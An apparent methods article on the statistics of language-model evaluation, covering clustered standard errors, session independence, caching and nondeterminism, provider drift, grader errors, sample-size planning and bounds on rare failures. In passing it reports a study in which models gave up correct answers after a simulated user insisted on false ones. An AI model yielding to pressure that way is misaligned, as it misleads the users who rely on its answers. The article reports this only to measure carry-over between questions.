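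Qiu took the missing information from the pilot. The correlation found there was used to calculate the design effect, and Qiu multiplied the ordinary interval by its square root. With ten templates, this raises the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. The correction brought coverage to between 0.93 and 0.98 on the concentrated mathematics draws and to 0.94 or 0.95 on the software tasks, even with a single repository. When Qiu counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, coverage was only 0.85 with twenty templates and 0.76 with ten. The correlation is also specific to a model and test, and Qiu did not try using one mathematics model's figure for another.

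### Sources and topics

Questions on the same topic also tend to succeed or fail together, but that doesn't always call for a wider interval. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision depends on how the data came about. An adjustment for sampling is justified when the population contains groups that are missing from the sample. Their simulated example estimates a treatment effect from a random sample of individuals that includes all 100 groups. The clustered standard error is 25 times the ordinary one, 0.100 against 0.004, yet the ordinary one is right, which the correlations alone would not have shown.

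Qiu's third test shows the same thing with language model results. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems with no record of shared sources, but each problem has a subject and a difficulty level, which together make 35 groups. Qiu first drew 12 groups at random and used all their problems. The mix of subjects and levels changed with each draw, and the ordinary interval covered the average only 58% of the time. The design effect predicted the extra spread fairly well (a factor of 3.14, against 2.87 measured), and widening the interval raised coverage to 95%. The extra spread came entirely from the changing mix, so it is not evidence that problems within a group share a source. When Qiu fixed the number of problems from every group, the ordinary interval covered the average 99% of the time.

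Fixed topics are *strata*, as in a stratified draw. Differences between them add no sampling error and can make the interval narrower. In the earlier corpus, the model got 90% of 400 general questions and 40% of 100 law questions right. The variance around each topic's own average is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.12, compared with 0.16 around the overall average. If the population has the same fixed mix of topics and the questions share no other sources, the standard error falls from 1.8 to 1.5 points.

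Whether a group is a source or a stratum depends on the claim. If an evaluator reports accuracy across LADDER's 20 subjects in equal proportions, the subjects are strata. If the claim is about academic knowledge in general, they are a sample from a longer list of subjects, and differences between them add to the uncertainty. Passages within a subject are sources in both cases, unless the claim is only about those passages. The 12 repositories in SWE-bench are strata for a claim about those 12 projects and sources for a claim about software projects in general.

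### Finding the sources in an existing corpus

Some datasets record the passage, template or repository each question came from. In others, the question identifiers indicate the source. One test set in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, had 195 prompt identifiers, but removing the suffix that marked each paraphrase left 75 distinct prompts. If the identifiers don't indicate the source, replacing all names and numbers with placeholders will expose simple template copies, and searching for similar wording can find possible paraphrases for a person to check.

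Model results are a less reliable guide. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, compared prompts by which models succeeded on them. They shuffled each model's results among the prompts, which keeps the model's average but breaks any link between prompts. On all four benchmarks, prompts were more alike in the real results than in the shuffled ones. Similar wording explained part of this, but they think weaknesses the models share are the more likely cause. Shuffling also removes any difference in difficulty between prompts, so a set of unrelated easy and hard questions would show the same pattern.

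Questions from differently labelled templates can also share a source. The 250 GSM-Symbolic templates come from 100 original questions, each appearing at two or three difficulty levels. Qiu initially split the templates into pilot and checking data separately at each level, and found that at least 28 of the pilot's roughly 35 original questions were also in the checking data.

When questions can be grouped at several levels, an evaluator can calculate the result at more than one. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, resamples 489 sources and then repeats the analysis with 132 broader groups. *SameFact* (2026), which compares models' responses to the same safety facts in different formats, resamples 43 families of templates and also leaves out one family at a time, which would show whether a single family was responsible for the result. Groups that are too narrow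 leave some dependence out of the calculation, while very broad groups may be too few for a reliable standard error. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a cautious rule of using whichever level gives the largest standard error.

Resampling whole sources instead of individual questions sometimes makes little difference. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling 200 shared contexts instead of 1,200 individual comparisons widened the intervals by 11–27% but did not change the models' ranking.

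### Drawing questions or whole sources

If a test has 100 passages with five questions each, an evaluator could choose 50 questions for a session by drawing ten whole passages, drawing 50 of the 500 questions at random, or drawing 50 passages and taking one question from each. All three methods give every question a 0.1 chance of selection. The table gives the standard error for each method, assuming a question variance of 0.15, an answer variance of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.5 between the expected scores of questions on the same passage.

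| Draw for each session | Population average, one session | Population average, 50 sessions | Corpus average, 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten whole passages | 10.0 points | 3.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 50 questions at random | 6.8 points | 3.1 points | 0.9 points |
| One question from each of 50 passages | 6.3 points | 3.1 points | 0.8 points |

Sampling whole passages is clearly worse for a single session. Over fifty sessions, the choice of design hardly affects the population average, because all three designs use the same 100 passages, but it still matters for the corpus average.

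van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, used the third method for a single sample from SQuAD, a reading test with several questions per passage. He drew 400 passages and one question from each, which removes the dependence within the sample. Repeating such a draw for every session does not remove it from the pooled results, because the other questions on each passage come up in later sessions. The evaluator still needs a clustered standard error, with all the answers on a passage, from every session, in one group.

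Drawing whole sources makes sense when each source takes a lot of work to set up, such as a software environment that can serve many tasks. Miller also recommends it for a trial run meant to estimate the variances, since drawing only one question per passage can't show how alike questions on the same passage are.

Choosing sources with equal probability and taking the same number of questions from each over-represents the smaller sources. On SWE-bench, this put the average score 3 to 4 points below the average over all 500 tasks. Weighting questions to account for their unequal chances of selection corrects this, unless some sources could not be selected at all. This happened when Qiu took all 40 tasks from one repository, because only three of the 12 repositories had that many.

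## Whether the sessions are independent

The variance formula divides the effect of session shifts by the number of sessions, which is right only if the sessions are independent. Both the question subsets and the model's behaviour must be independent across sessions. The evaluator controls the subsets and can make them independent by drawing each session's questions separately at random. The independence of the model's behaviour depends on the software around the model, the company that runs it and the grader. Nothing that happens in session 12 can be allowed to change the answers in session 13, and no common cause can be allowed to affect both. Even if all fifty subsets are drawn at random, the model may remember earlier sessions, or its provider may replace it halfway through.

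### What session shifts cost

Suppose session shifts in the running example have a standard deviation of 4 points, which makes the session variance 0.0016. The table shows the standard error of the corpus average, in points, for different session sizes with the same 2,500 answers in total. The question variance is still 0.15 and the answer variance is still 0.05.

| Sessions | Questions per session | No session shifts | Shifts of 4 points |
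|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 250 | 0.71 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 500 | 0.45 | 1.84 |

Long sessions are better when there are no shifts, because a question cannot repeat within a session, but short sessions are better when there are shifts, because more separate shifts average out. An evaluator who ran 10 sessions of 250 questions and ignored the shifts would report a standard error of 0.71 points, less than half the true figure. These numbers assume that each session gets its own shift, and the true error is larger if a shift lasts for many sessions.

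### Earlier questions in the same conversation

If a session is one conversation, the model reads the earlier questions and answers each time it answers a new question, so an early mistake, an odd answer format or a remark from the user can affect everything that follows. Suppose a model that otherwise averages 72% gets nothing right in the second half of one session in ten. It loses 36 points in each of those sessions, which lowers its overall average by 3.6 points and raises the standard error of that average from 0.86 to about 1.8 points.

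Running more sessions cannot fix the fall in the average. Once answers depend on earlier questions, session scores are no longer unbiased. They estimate how well the model answers partway through a conversation of random questions, which may differ from how well it answers them one at a time.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, measured how much an earlier exchange can affect later answers. They picked facts that a model got right in two different wordings, had a simulated user insist on a false answer until the model accepted it, and then asked the question again. With the whole conversation in its context, Llama 3.2 3B was right in 16 of 46 cases, compared with 42 when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the argument. The other models they tested this way showed no significant gap after correction for multiple tests. The effect also weakened after further exchanges.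 In another test, the same Llama model was right in 24 of 47 cases immediately after the argument, in 33 after five neutral exchanges and in 39 in a fresh conversation.

Qwen 3.5 4B also accepted the false answer 27 percentage points more often when the user spread the pressure over several turns than when the user applied it all at the end. Few tests include a user who argues with the model like this, so the figures show how much carry-over can affect answers in a bad case. They are most relevant to sessions with a simulated user who gives feedback, as in LADDER. LADDER avoided the problem by leaving earlier turns out of the answering prompt.

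Sending each question in a fresh context removes carry-over between questions. If the conversation is part of the test, the evaluator can shuffle the questions in every session so that the same ones don't always come last.

Putting several questions in one prompt has the same weakness and can also cause scoring errors. If the model skips number 12, a program that reads the answers in order will match every later answer to the wrong question. Several answers to one question may also be more alike if they come from a single request than if they come from separate requests. For this reason, van Buuren made a separate call for each of his ten repeats, although it cost more.

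### Memory, stored answers and seeds

Some chat products save facts about a user and add them to later conversations. If all fifty sessions run from one account, session 30 may start with notes from the first 29. Files that an agent writes in one session may also still be there in the next. Requests through a provider's API (the interface that programs use) normally carry only the text that the evaluator sends, so they don't include saved facts about the user. In a chat product, the evaluator can turn memory off, and an agent needs a clean copy of its working environment for each session. A simple test is to mention an invented word in one session and ask about it in the next. If the answer draws on the earlier mention, the sessions are connected, but other information may carry over even if the word doesn't.

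Stored answers are a different problem. Some test programs save the answer to each request and return it when the same request comes up again, so that a crashed run can resume without repeating completed requests. A fixed *sampling seed*, which sets the random numbers the model uses to pick its words, has much the same effect. If every session uses the same seed and sends each question separately, a repeated question gets the same random numbers and usually the same answer.

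If sessions reuse stored answers or the same random seed, the evaluator can end up with five copies of one answer to a question instead of five separate answers. Under rotation, the standard error of the corpus average is then √(0.05/500), or 1.0 points, instead of 0.45. The larger error doesn't show in the results, because five identical answers to every question make the answer variance look like zero and the corpus average look exact. The remedy is to turn off stored answers and give each session its own recorded seed. At a temperature well above zero, long answers that match word for word suggest that something is still repeating them.

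### Server load at temperature zero

On a busy server, a repeated question often gets different answers even at temperature zero, where the answer should always be the same. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up the sums. When two possible next words are almost tied, the difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

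In a test described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. A fixed seed does not prevent this variation because it controls only the random choice of words (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

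Calculations saved from earlier requests can also change an answer. Servers save intermediate calculations for text that several requests begin with, such as shared instructions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of reusing them on 80 tool-use tasks, sending one request at a time at temperature zero. Without reuse, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations. Reuse changed what a Qwen model did in 37% of tasks at ordinary precision and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits. The saved calculations depend on what the server has already processed, so one session can affect the next even when the model has no memory. With the compressed model and default settings, repeated runs differed in 20% to 29% of tasks, depending on task order.

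Most of this is harmless to an average score. In the same study, using saved calculations turned some right answers to school mathematics problems wrong and some wrong ones right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. Rounding therefore mainly adds variance to the answers, which averages out. It would matter more if it raised or lowered accuracy across a whole session, but there is no obvious reason to expect that.

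Exact repeatability is possible but slow. Thinking Machines Lab's improved repeatable version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a single request that needed exact repeatability cut the whole server's output by 56%. An evaluator who only wants an average would do better to use the computing time for more answers. Those who run their own server and need identical sessions can turn off the reuse of saved calculations, but they should check that it worked. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, the software's command for clearing saved calculations reported success but left them in place.

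### Changes to a hosted model

A change to the model, or to the software that runs it, is more serious because it can shift the scores of every later session in the same direction. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same models with the same prompts at temperature zero on six programs that serve language models. A small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the reference program and 61.9% with another, Ollama. They trace such gaps partly to different default settings, which an evaluator can correct, and partly to numerical differences. On a hosted service, the evaluator usually cannot see which program is running.

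The best-known early example of drift comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June (cited in *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026). They compared two openly different versions, so an evaluator could have avoided mixing them by requesting one version by name. This is not always possible. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers. All nine offer dated or numbered model names, but only five document a name that stays fixed to one snapshot, and only two publish a list of which snapshot each general name currently refers to. For example, the name "deepseek-chat" has been in use since May 2024, while the model behind it has gone through several versions. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one in the published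 safety evaluation.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*) looked for undisclosed changes to 189 hosted models by sending each one the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months. They compared the probabilities each model gave to its possible first tokens and found 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them, and the researchers could not tell a new model from a change of hardware. The rate works out at 0.86 changes per model per year. If changes come at random, fifty nightly sessions have about an 11% chance of including one. The rate varied widely by provider, from 2.2 changes per model per year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI.

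Faults can have the same effect as deliberate updates. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). In the worst hour, one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Using a fixed version name would not have protected an evaluator testing during that period.

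Scores also vary from day to day when nothing has changed, which is easy to mistake for drift. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran about a hundred everyday tasks on many models every day from 17 to 31 August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 swapped places several times, and the researchers conclude that performance varies meaningfully from day to day. They do not compare the swaps with what chance alone would produce. If the answer variance was 0.05, as in the running example, an unchanged model's score on a hundred tasks would typically move by about 3 points from one day to the next, enough to reorder models with similar scores. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1's average results were relatively stable over five days of testing, including a weekend.

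Scores might depend on the time of day if providers save computing power when demand is high. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) sent one physics question to a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no long-term trend but report daily and weekly cycles that account for 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and move the score by up to 14 points.

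The evidence for these cycles is weaker than it appears. The researchers found six peaks, but they tested about 88 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about four would cross the threshold by chance. Their figures also imply that the ten-answer averages had a variance of about 0.0069, compared with 0.0068 for independent answers with the spread they report. Time effects could therefore have a standard deviation of about 1 point, or perhaps 3 if chance hid some of the variation. Their advice to spread the measurements evenly over a full week is still sensible for anyone who wants a typical score, since fifty sessions at midnight would all fall at the same point in any daily cycle.

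An evaluator can reduce the risk of mixing versions by requesting a dated snapshot and finishing the run quickly. Saving any version information returned with each answer also helps. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI, for example, provides a "system fingerprint" to help users track changes.

### Errors the grader repeats

All the sessions may also share a grader. If the answer key is wrong for 15 of the 500 questions and the model answers all 15 correctly, the reported corpus average will be 3 points too low, however many sessions the evaluator runs. The session scores vary no more than they would under a correct key, so their spread doesn't reveal the error.

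Rules for scoring answers can cause the same kind of error. *GardenBench* marks an answer wrong if it comes with extra text. Anthropic's models often added their reasoning despite instructions not to, and lost marks even when the answer was right. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues chose this rule because they also want to know whether models follow instructions. In a test of knowledge, the rule would lower one company's scores in every session.

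AI graders can vary as well. Pape and colleagues ran every test with 12 different seeds. On the mathematics, science and programming tests, the reference program gave each model the same score all 12 times. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that a language model usually grades, the scores varied by a tenth or two of a point, and the most likely explanation is the grader. An update to the grader in the middle of a run could change the scores much more, and this would look like a change in the model under test. To avoid this, the evaluator can save all the answers and grade them together at the end, in random order.

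Grading errors that every session shares can be found only by comparing the grades with those of a more reliable grader. Dutta and colleagues checked their automatic grader by having two people independently label 160 conversations. For a corpus of questions, human graders should check one answer to each of many questions, since several answers to the same question are likely to share a grading mistake.

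### Many measurements of one system

Fifty clean sessions with one model version on one day are still repeated measurements of one system on one occasion. They can show precisely how that version performed that day. Treating them as fifty systems or fifty occasions is *pseudoreplication*, which means counting repeated measurements of one thing as if they came from many.

Suppose a model's performance varies between days with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the evaluator wants its long-run average on the corpus. With all fifty sessions on one day, the standard error is

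$$\sqrt{0.000074 + \frac{0.0016}{1}} = 0.041$$

or 4.1 points, and further sessions on the same day can hardly reduce it. Ten sessions on each of five days give 2.0 points, and one session on each of fifty days gives 1.03. The evaluator who ran everything on one day would see none of this variation and would calculate a standard error of 0.86.

The same applies to model versions, except that an evaluator often has only one. In *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for asking models the same question repeatedly, Żatuchin (2026) distinguishes repeated queries to one snapshot from independent observations of a population. He also argues that answers are dependent because each word depends on the words before it. But that dependence is within each answer and doesn't by itself make one answer depend on another. Repeated answers can be independent evidence about one snapshot without showing how much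 the next version will differ.

The best schedule for the sessions therefore depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know whether today's version beats yesterday's should run all the sessions close together, while a hospital that will use a service for a year has more reason to spread them out. If the version changes during a long run, the hospital can treat the change as part of what it is measuring, but the developer has to separate the results by version.

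### Checking for session effects

Comparing the spread of the session scores with the spread expected from the draws and chance answers alone gives one check on independence. In the running example, the expected standard deviation is √(0.185/50), or 6.1 points. Session shifts of 4 points raise it to 7.3. With fifty sessions, the observed standard deviation would exceed 7.1 by chance only 5% of the time, so a higher figure is a reason to investigate. But the check would miss shifts of 4 points about four times in ten, and shifts of 2 points more than eight times in ten.

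Most of the spread comes from some subsets being harder than others, so the check works much better if the evaluator corrects for difficulty. For each answer, the evaluator subtracts the model's average on the same question in the other sessions, then averages these differences within each session. Under rotation with five answers per question, the expected standard deviation falls to 3.5 points, and shifts of 4 points raise it to more than 5, which the check would detect nearly every time.

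Plotting the scores by date can reveal a change that the overall spread hides. Suppose the model gets 6 points worse after session 25. The expected spread of the session scores rises only from 6.1 to 6.8 points, which is too little to notice. The difference between the mean scores of the first 25 sessions and the last 25 has a standard error of 1.7 points, so a 6-point gap stands out. The evaluator should choose the dividing date from outside information, such as a provider's announcement, or fix it in advance. Trying every date and keeping the largest gap will often suggest a change that didn't happen.

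Scores by position in the session show whether the model gets better or worse as a conversation goes on. Each position has only 50 answers, so its score has a standard error of about 6 points, and it is better to group positions. Averaging over ten positions reduces the standard error to about 2 points.

The evaluator can also repeat a few *anchor questions* in every session. Because these never change, differences in question difficulty do not affect the comparison. Ten anchors per session would measure the difference between the first and second halves of the run almost as precisely as fifty random questions per session, with a standard error of 2.0 points instead of 1.7. The anchors should be left out of the pooled score or weighted to account for always being selected. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a similar system that sends a fixed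 set of prompts to a hosted model and uses a statistical test that remains valid however often the tester checks the result. Where a provider reveals token probabilities, the one-letter test by Chauvin and colleagues is far cheaper, at about 14 cents a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. It can show that something changed, but not whether the model's answers got worse.

None of these comparisons can detect an effect that is the same in every session. Zhou and colleagues note this limit in their study of repeated programming attempts, where they could look for differences between the five runs but not for a link that affected all five equally. Rerunning some questions in isolation, preferably on the same day, can reveal effects of the conversation.

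Suppose the evaluator takes five questions from the second half of each session and asks each one again in a fresh context, giving 250 pairs of answers. In 20 pairs, the model is right only in the fresh context, and in 8 it is right only in the conversation. With an answer variance of 0.05, chance alone would produce about 25 such disagreements, split roughly evenly. The net difference of 12 in 250 is 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 8.9. The conversation is probably lowering the score, so the evaluator has to decide whether the claim is about accuracy on questions asked alone or in long conversations.

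## Choosing the numbers before the run

The standard error formulas need only rough values for the variances, so an evaluator can estimate how precise a test will be before running it. The calculation often shows that the corpus has too few questions to support the claim, a problem that extra sessions cannot fix.

### The claim and the margin

The evaluator first decides which average to estimate and the largest error they can accept. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the corpus average in the running example to within 2 points, with 95% confidence. That requires a standard error of 1.02 points or less. With a question variance of 0.15 and an answer variance of 0.05, fresh draws need 36 sessions of 50 questions, while rotation needs one cycle of ten sessions.

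A hospital that wants to estimate the population average to within 3 points needs a standard error of 1.53. With this corpus, as calculated earlier, the standard error is 1.93 points after fifty sessions and can never fall below 1.73. Doubling the corpus to 1,000 questions while still collecting 2,500 answers lowers the standard error to 1.51, which is just enough.

### A small pilot

Few evaluators know their variances in advance. A pilot with two or three answers per question can estimate them, provided the questions are a random sample and each answer to a question comes from a separate session.

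Suppose the pilot asks 100 questions three times each. The model gets 65 questions right every time, 10 right twice, 5 right once and 20 never. Adapting the earlier calculation from five answers per question to three gives an answer variance of 0.05 and a question variance of 0.147.

These estimates are rough. Another pilot of the same size could easily have 8 or 22 questions with mixed results instead of 15, which would put the estimated answer variance between 0.03 and 0.07. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore advises adding a margin to the sample size calculated from the pilot. When Zhou and colleagues tried small pilots on half of their programming problems, most of the error came from the choice of problems, so adding questions improves a pilot more than collecting a fourth or fifth answer to each one.

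A cheaper model can sometimes be used to choose the numbers for the model under test. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) studied how many rewordings of a prompt are needed before the average settles to within one point. The number differed between datasets and between models. Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many rewordings as the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a number chosen using the smaller model would have been enough for the larger one. This evidence comes from one pair of related models and concerns the number of rewordings, not the number of questions.

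### From the variances to N, m and S

If every question gets R answers and there are no session shifts, the corpus size needed for a given standard error of the population average is

$$N = \frac{V_q + V_a/R}{\text{SE}^2}$$

The table applies this to the hospital's margin of 3 points.

| Answers per question | Questions needed | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 854 | 854 |
| 2 | 747 | 1,494 |
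| 5 | 683 | 3,415 |
| 10 | 662 | 6,620 |
| Unlimited | 641 | no limit |

Asking 854 questions once gives the same margin of error as asking 683 questions five times, with a quarter of the answers. An evaluator with no pilot can plan for the worst case. With right-or-wrong scoring, the question and answer variances add up to at most 0.25, so 1,068 independent questions asked once are enough for a margin of 3 points. If the questions share sources, the evaluator has to multiply these question counts by the design effect.

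The evaluator chooses the session size m and the number of sessions S last, once the total number of answers is fixed. Suppose the hospital settles on two answers per question and rounds the corpus up to 750. Rotation then uses 15 blocks of 50 questions, and two cycles take 30 sessions. If session shifts have a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin grows from 3.0 to 3.3 points. With 100 sessions of 15 questions, it would be 3.1. Rotation covers the whole corpus either way, but fresh draws may not, so an evaluator who prefers them should also check the expected coverage.

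### Power and the smallest detectable difference

An evaluator comparing two models needs to know whether the test could detect a difference large enough to matter. *Power* is the chance that a test finds a significant difference when the true difference has a given size. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%.

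A 95% test calls a difference significant when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would fall short half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Miller turns this into a formula for the number of independent questions, assuming both models answer the same ones:

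$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{\omega^2 + V_A/K_A + V_B/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the difference to detect, $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the two models' answer variances, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are how many answers each gives per question. ω² is the variance across questions of the gap between the models' expected scores. It is small when the same questions are hard for both models.

In Miller's first example, ω² is 1/9 and the answers do not vary by chance. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes about 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. His second example has 198 questions and an answer variance of 1/6 for each model. The minimum detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Asking about 609 questions once each would also detect a 7.5-point difference, with less than a third as many answers as asking 198 questions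 ten times.

Miller sets ω² to 1/9 by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' expected scores, but his formula gives 1/12 for that correlation. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one-third. With 1/12, the first example needs 727 questions, and the detectable difference in the second falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The mistake does not affect the method, but it shows how much the results depend on a correlation that evaluators often have to guess.

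In the running example, suppose both models have the usual variances and a correlation of 0.5, so ω² is 0.15. Under rotation, with five answers per question from each model, the smallest population difference the test can reliably detect is 5.2 points. Unlimited repetition would reduce this only to 4.9 points. Detecting a 3-point difference with five answers per question would take 1,483 questions. For the difference on these particular 500 questions, ω² does not enter the calculation, and the same run can detect 1.8 points.

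If the true population difference is 3 points, the run has only a 37% chance of detecting it. Any difference it did detect would be an overestimate, because an observed difference must exceed 3.6 points to be significant. Zhou and colleagues report a similar limit for their study. With 99 problems, they could not reliably detect an effect of less than about 5 points from changing the prompt, so they do not claim that the prompts are equivalent.

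### When repeats are worth their cost

The calculations so far count answers and questions separately, but a new question may cost far more than an answer because someone has to write it, check it and make sure it has not leaked into training data. Zhou and colleagues work out how many answers per question give the most precise population average for a fixed budget.

Let $c_q$ be the cost of a question and $c_a$ the cost of an answer. A budget B pays for $N = B/(c_q + Rc_a)$ questions with R answers each, so the variance is

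$$\frac{(V_q + V_a/R)(c_q + Rc_a)}{B}$$

Multiplying out the top gives four terms, of which only two depend on R. One, $RV_qc_a$, grows with R because money spent on repeats cannot buy questions. The other, $V_ac_q/R$, shrinks because repeats average out the chance in the answers. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_a\,c_q}{V_q\,c_a}}$$

Suppose a question costs $3 and an answer costs one cent. With the running example's variances, the best number of answers per question is √(300/3) = 10. A budget of $1,550 buys 500 questions at that rate and gives a standard error of 1.76 points. With one answer per question, the same budget buys 515 questions and gives a standard error of 1.97 points. Anything from five to twenty answers per question keeps the standard error within 0.02 points of the minimum, so rough cost estimates are enough.

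Zhou and colleagues find the same flatness in their data. Five runs are optimal there if a problem costs about 88 times as much as an answer. If the true ratio is ten times higher, using five runs makes the interval only 1.3% wider than the optimum would, and if it is ten times lower, 9% wider.

When more questions take no extra effort to obtain, as with a large public collection that the evaluator has only partly used, the rule is to ask as many as possible once each. It is still worth asking some of them twice, so that the evaluator can separate the variance between questions from the variance between answers to the same question. The rule does not apply to the corpus average, because adding questions would change the average itself rather than make the estimate more precise.

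### Why a standard number of runs does not transfer

The corrected version of Żatuchin's Dice Roll study withdraws the run counts recommended in the first version, which were five to seven for exploratory work, 10 to 12 for confirmatory work and 15 to 20 for rigorous work. Those recommendations relied on reliability figures computed from synthetic data, which the analysis code had used in place of the study data.

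Reliability here means the share of the variance in the questions' averages that comes from real differences between questions:

$$G = \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_a/R}$$

The study counts how many brands a model names when someone asks for recommendations. The corrected version compares a set of 250 distinct questions, put to three models five times each, with five versions of a single question about Valentine's gifts, put to Gemini ten times each. (The variances are on a logarithmic scale, and those for the 250 questions treat each combination of model and question as a separate item.)

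| | 250 distinct questions | Five versions of one question |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between items | 0.414 | 0.006 |
| Variance between repeated answers | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| Reliability at five runs | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| Runs needed for a reliability of 0.80 | 1 | 56 |

The repeated answers varied by almost the same amount in both cases. The required number of runs differs because the 250 questions covered a much wider range of subjects than the five versions did. The figure of 56 is close to a guess, because the 95% interval for the reliability of 0.27 is 0.00 to 0.52. The data are therefore compatible with 19 runs being enough or with no number being enough.

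Żatuchin now recommends a pilot of about ten runs, followed by $4V_a/V_q$ runs for a reliability of 0.80. In the running example this gives 1.3, so two answers per question are enough to tell easy questions from hard ones. He tested the approach on three datasets from other research teams, using the first ten runs to predict the reliability of other numbers of runs. Of the 39 predictions, 37 were within 0.05. One of the datasets contains the results of political orientation tests on 24 models. At five runs, 22 of these models reached a reliability of 0.80, while one had about 0.07.

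Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which sells a product that uses the protocol, and the five datasets he reanalyses come from his own earlier studies. Withdrawing the tiers goes against his commercial interest. The outside datasets support the variance rule, though none of them is about brands.

High reliability also doesn't mean a test can detect a difference between two particular prompts. In Żatuchin's simulations, five runs of each prompt gave his main test a 15–19% chance of detecting a large difference, and raising that chance to 80% took 15 to 25 runs.

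A fixed count can still make sense within one project if it is based on that project's variances. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared 10 reasoning methods on a single model, and 12 models with a direct prompt, repeating each test 30 times. Its power analysis found that at least nine runs were needed to detect whether the variation was too large for a 5-point difference to be reliable. With 30 runs, the median confidence interval was less than 2 points wide. A project with different tasks or a different target would have to repeat the analysis.

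### Failures too rare to appear

Sometimes the evaluator wants to show that a model almost never does something, such as recommending a fatal dose. If the run finds no failures, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean certainty. A better method asks how high the failure rate could be before a clean run became implausible. With n independent trials and a failure rate p, the chance of no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives

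$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for use with more than 30 patients. Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 independent prompts without a failure.

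The upper bound on the failure rate depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose none of the 2,500 answers in the running example is a failure. If failures occur at random and every question is equally risky, there were 2,500 trials and the bound is 0.12%. But if certain questions trigger the failure and others never do, asking the same question five times counts as only one trial, so there were about 500 trials and the bound for new questions is 0.6%.

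| What a failure depends on | Independent trials | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in each answer | 2,500 | 0.12% of answers |
| The question | about 500 | 0.6% of questions |
| The passage, with five questions on each | 100 | 3% of passages |
| Something that affects a whole session | 50 | 6% of sessions |

The evaluator usually doesn't know which row applies, because no failures have occurred. If the questions are independent, 0.6% is the safer figure for a claim about new questions. It is an upper bound on the share of questions that would produce at least one failure when asked as often as these were, and the failure rate per answer cannot be higher than that share.

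Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires 3,000 different questions, and lowering it to 0.01% requires 30,000. Running more sessions on the same 500 questions does not lower it. If one question in a thousand triggers a failure, a random corpus of 500 has only a 39% chance of containing at least one such question. Plans should also allow for the possibility of a failure, since a single one among n trials raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

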